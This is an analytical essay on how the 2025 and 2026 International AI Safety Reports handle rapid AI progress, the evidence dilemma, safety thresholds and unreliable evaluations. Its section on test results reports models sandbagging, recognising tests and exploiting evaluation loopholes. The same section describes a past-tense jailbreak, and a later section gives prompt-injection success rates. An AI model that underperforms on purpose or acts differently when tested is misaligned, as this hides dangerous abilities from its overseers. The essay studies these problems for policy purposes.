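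The 2025 report described inference-time scaling as a potentially more effective way to improve models and a possible alternative if larger training runs brought smaller returns. It separately judged that sudden, broad improvements in algorithms were rare but could not be ruled out. The surprise was how soon inference-time scaling, a method the report had already covered, produced such strong results.

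Inference-time scaling poses a problem for any policy that uses training compute to decide which models need attention, because a developer can make a trained model more capable without adding to its training compute, although each answer then costs more. The International AI Safety Report had already warned that uncertainty about algorithmic progress complicates such policies. Bengio noted that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed that researchers were successfully working to lower the costs of inference-time scaling.

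He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments, and that there was no evidence yet of o3's real-world effects. He concluded that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without much scientific evidence, a problem the reports call the "evidence dilemma".

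## The 2026 report and the problem of deciding before the evidence arrives

The executive summary of the 2025 International AI Safety Report described an evidence dilemma for governments. Measures based on weak evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could make it too late to reduce the risk.

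The 2025 edition argued that preparation becomes more valuable the faster a risk grows, and gave the example of AI-assisted cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. But this case did not need a sudden gain in ability. GPT-3 could already write fluent text in 2020, and most students first got easy access to such a model when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a date that even a perfect forecast of test scores would not have predicted.

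The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. Its summary of the dilemma no longer mentions sudden leaps and instead says that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess.

Steady progress is enough to cause this problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months. METR measures a task's length by the time a human professional would need. At that rate, task length grows about elevenfold in two years, while major laws often take years to draft, negotiate and implement.

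Acting early is also risky, because a poor rule can become entrenched. Some rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Inference-time scaling already makes that amount a worse guide to what a model can do. So does distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

More efficient training methods also weaken such a rule. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. They write that progress at the upper end could cut the requirement by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. This looks too low, since a sixfold improvement every year for four years would cut it by a factor of nearly 1,300.

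Some of the missing evidence already exists, but companies hold it. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems they ran into and how their models did on internal tests. They also have systems more capable than the ones they sell. Waiting will not give a government this information unless companies disclose it. The EU and California have begun to require some disclosure, although Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge the effects.

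### Deciding in advance what would trigger action

The 2025 edition described three ways to ease the dilemma: early warning systems, safeguards that take effect when new evidence of risk appears, and requirements that developers provide evidence of safety before release. By the 2026 edition, companies had tried versions of all three.

Between the editions, Bengio's team published two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025, because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the November one as the second of two on its page for the *Second key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026, so there had apparently been no third by then.

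*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 AI companies with a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document that describes how a company will test and control its most capable models. More than half of these companies had announced their frameworks that year. Many of the frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which a company chooses its response before it knows whether it will need one. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level.

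Developers can present evidence of safety before release as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear engineering already use safety cases. Several leading AI developers refer to them in their frameworks, but experts disagree about whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) contains the best example of these ideas in use. Anthropic could neither establish nor rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so it released the model with the stronger protections. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after deciding that the model's technical knowledge counted as an early warning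 sign.

The evidence was mixed. In one study, language models were better at troubleshooting virology experiments than 94% of the experts tested. But many studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated, and researchers still disagreed about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker. The companies acted before that disagreement was resolved. Their precaution was fairly mild, since they still released the models.

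### What happened to "emergent"

The First Key Update cites neither Wei's paper on emergent abilities nor Schaeffer's reply. Its account of recent progress helps explain why. Many of the biggest gains of the previous year had come from techniques applied after the main training run, such as rewarding models for correct solutions, and from using more computation when the models were run. Developers were still building larger models, and the four largest training runs to date all produced models published in 2025. But the debate about what happens as models grow was less relevant to the main source of improvement.

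The Second Key Update mentions "the emergence of new capabilities" when discussing how training data shapes a model. It says researchers are unsure which features of the data and the training process matter. It does not discuss whether the resulting gains are sudden.

The 2026 report returns to the dispute in section 1.3. It states that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers call "such sudden jumps" emergent capabilities. This definition is narrower than the 2025 edition's, which noted that emergence is not always sudden. Wei's paper (reference 220) is one of five sources cited for the jumps, along with the work by Biderman, Ganguli, Du and Gadre that the 2025 edition also cited.

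The 2026 report cites Schaeffer's "mirage" paper (reference 222) to show that researchers disagree about "how unpredictable these capability leaps truly are". This suits the paper much better than the 2025 edition's use of it as evidence of progress in prediction. But the report still does not explain the paper's argument about metrics, so a reader would not learn what the disagreement is about.

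The example has changed too. In the 2025 edition, models of a certain size could add large numbers when they worked step by step. In the 2026 edition, performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step, "rather than gradually improving at this as models scaled". Because a better prompt can raise an existing model's score, the new wording describes an ability that people found late. It poorly illustrates Wei and Schaeffer's disagreement about how performance changes between smaller and larger models.

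Bengio and colleagues are cautious about forecasting in general. They present four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treat all four as plausible. The inputs to such forecasts are also uncertain. In the summary of section 1.3, they write that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text they write that current trends imply about 3,000-fold growth. Fivefold annual growth would produce the first figure in three years and about the second in five.

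### When test results are unreliable

The 2026 report gives much more attention to the evaluation gap, meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They can overestimate or underestimate either one.

Tests can make a system look more capable than it is. If test questions appear in the training data, a model may reproduce memorised answers. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues describe an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in which up to 35% of the text matched the benchmark word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. In a realistic simulation of customer service, the best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. A regulator who relied only on benchmark scores might respond to an ability that models barely have outside the test.

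For safety, the more worrying error is a test that understates a system's capabilities or dangers. Some models have done worse in evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. Some can also tell a test from real use and respond differently. In October 2025, the First Key Update attributed such findings to a few studies, mostly in laboratories. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed a key development of the year: it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

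Other failures do not involve the model detecting anything. In one study, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Other researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

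Because these problems make tests unreliable, a developer may not know what its current model can do, whereas a sudden gain makes the next model's abilities hard to predict from today's scores. Schaeffer's remedy, a finer score, does not help much here. If a model gives worse answers during a test, partial credit will only measure those worse answers more precisely. The scores could even show a misleading trend. If three generations of a model could do 20%, 40% and 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but the newest one recognised the test and scored 35%, progress would appear to have stopped.

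### Can uncertainty justify any precaution?

Nobody can prove that the next model will have no dangerous abilities. Someone could therefore use unpredictability to argue for almost any restriction, however burdensome, and no test result would count as evidence against that argument.

It is hard to weigh a safeguard's costs against its benefits when the probability of an accident is uncertain. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would halve the damage from an accident that would otherwise cost £10 billion. It is worth paying for if the chance of the accident is above 0.2%. If experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, the calculation cannot show whether the safeguard is worth buying. And if one imagines a large enough accident, nearly every safeguard seems worth buying.

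The reports partly answer this by counting the harm from premature rules as one side of the dilemma, and the 2026 edition warns against overreacting to technical advances that may have no practical use. Bengio and colleagues also write that including a risk in the report does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for policy action. If-then commitments also limit early action, because the most burdensome measures apply only after a particular finding.

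That limit is weaker when the trigger is a failure to rule something out. The 2026 report says it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task, so a strict version of this trigger might apply to every new model. To keep precautions proportionate, someone would have to say how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues find that company frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and that there is no established process for checking a developer's decision before release. The report does not propose a limit because it makes no policy recommendations.

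### Can a threshold work if the test misses the ability?

Critics can also object that these rules are too weak. Suppose a company will add safeguards once a model succeeds at 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. The model could manage 40%, but it scores 5% because the testers used a poor prompt, so the company does not add the safeguards. A rule to act when danger cannot be ruled out helps if the result is inconclusive, but here the result looks reassuring. A company also cannot set a threshold for an ability it has not thought of, and most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour.

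The reports' main answer is defence-in-depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. A developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen its outputs and watch for misuse after release. It can also release a model to a small group first. Governments can collect incident reports and prepare society to recover from incidents that the safeguards don't prevent.

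How well layered safeguards work depends on whether they fail independently. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get through when the failures are unrelated, but 10% get through when all three miss the same attacks. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers designed methods to break each layer in turn, and that attackers using prompt injection (feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards) still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

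Later layers also offer little protection if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone can then download the model and remove many of its safeguards, and the company cannot recall it when someone discovers a new ability. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues accept that it remains hard to predict whether safeguards will protect against "unknown unknowns". Defence-in-depth is a reasonable way to limit the damage from a missed ability, but it does not make the threshold reliable.

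### Two tests of the argument from 2026

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans could solve all of the test's environments, but leading AI models scored under 1%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

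A rise this large in eight months supports the reports' concern about speed. A government that began drafting a rule in March, assuming that models could not do such tasks, would probably still have been drafting it in November. But scores from two dates cannot show whether the gain was sudden. Scores may have risen steadily through the models released in between, and those models differed in much more than size.

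The gap of almost 30 points between the two setups matters as much as the rise. The same model produced both scores, so an evaluator who used only the standard setup would have seen much less of what the model could do on this test. Even the perfect score does not show how well the model reasons outside the benchmark.

The other test concerns training loss. Since 2023, the official reports have started from the premise that loss and average scores are predictable but specific abilities are not. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

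Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, doubling a model's parameters three times lowers a loss of 1 to about 0.95, then 0.90, then 0.85, with each drop slightly smaller than the last. Developers would need to make models larger at an increasing rate to keep the loss falling at the same speed.

This does not refute scaling laws, which describe what happens when a developer enlarges a model while keeping the training method much the same. If the method improves, the whole curve can shift down, and a forecast of loss based on the old curve will be too high. The data also cover only one company's models and one kind of text. Even so, the claim that loss is predictable now needs qualifying, because loss is much less predictable over several years in which methods change than it is for a known method.

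Bengio and colleagues had warned that scaling laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and might not hold beyond the range researchers had observed. They gave the example of GPT-4.5, a disappointment that OpenAI discontinued even though its technical gains were in line with the laws. They also considered whether progress might speed up, and cited a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and generalists with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Loss is too narrow a measure to show which group was right, but the possibility of such rapid progress will be harder to dismiss if the acceleration that METR calculated continues.

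A faster drop in loss could also leave less time for warnings. If other abilities have loss thresholds like those Du and colleagues found for some exams, and loss keeps falling this quickly, models will reach those thresholds sooner. Developers who test at fixed intervals, as the UK government suggested in 2023, would then have fewer chances to notice an ability before it becomes dangerous.
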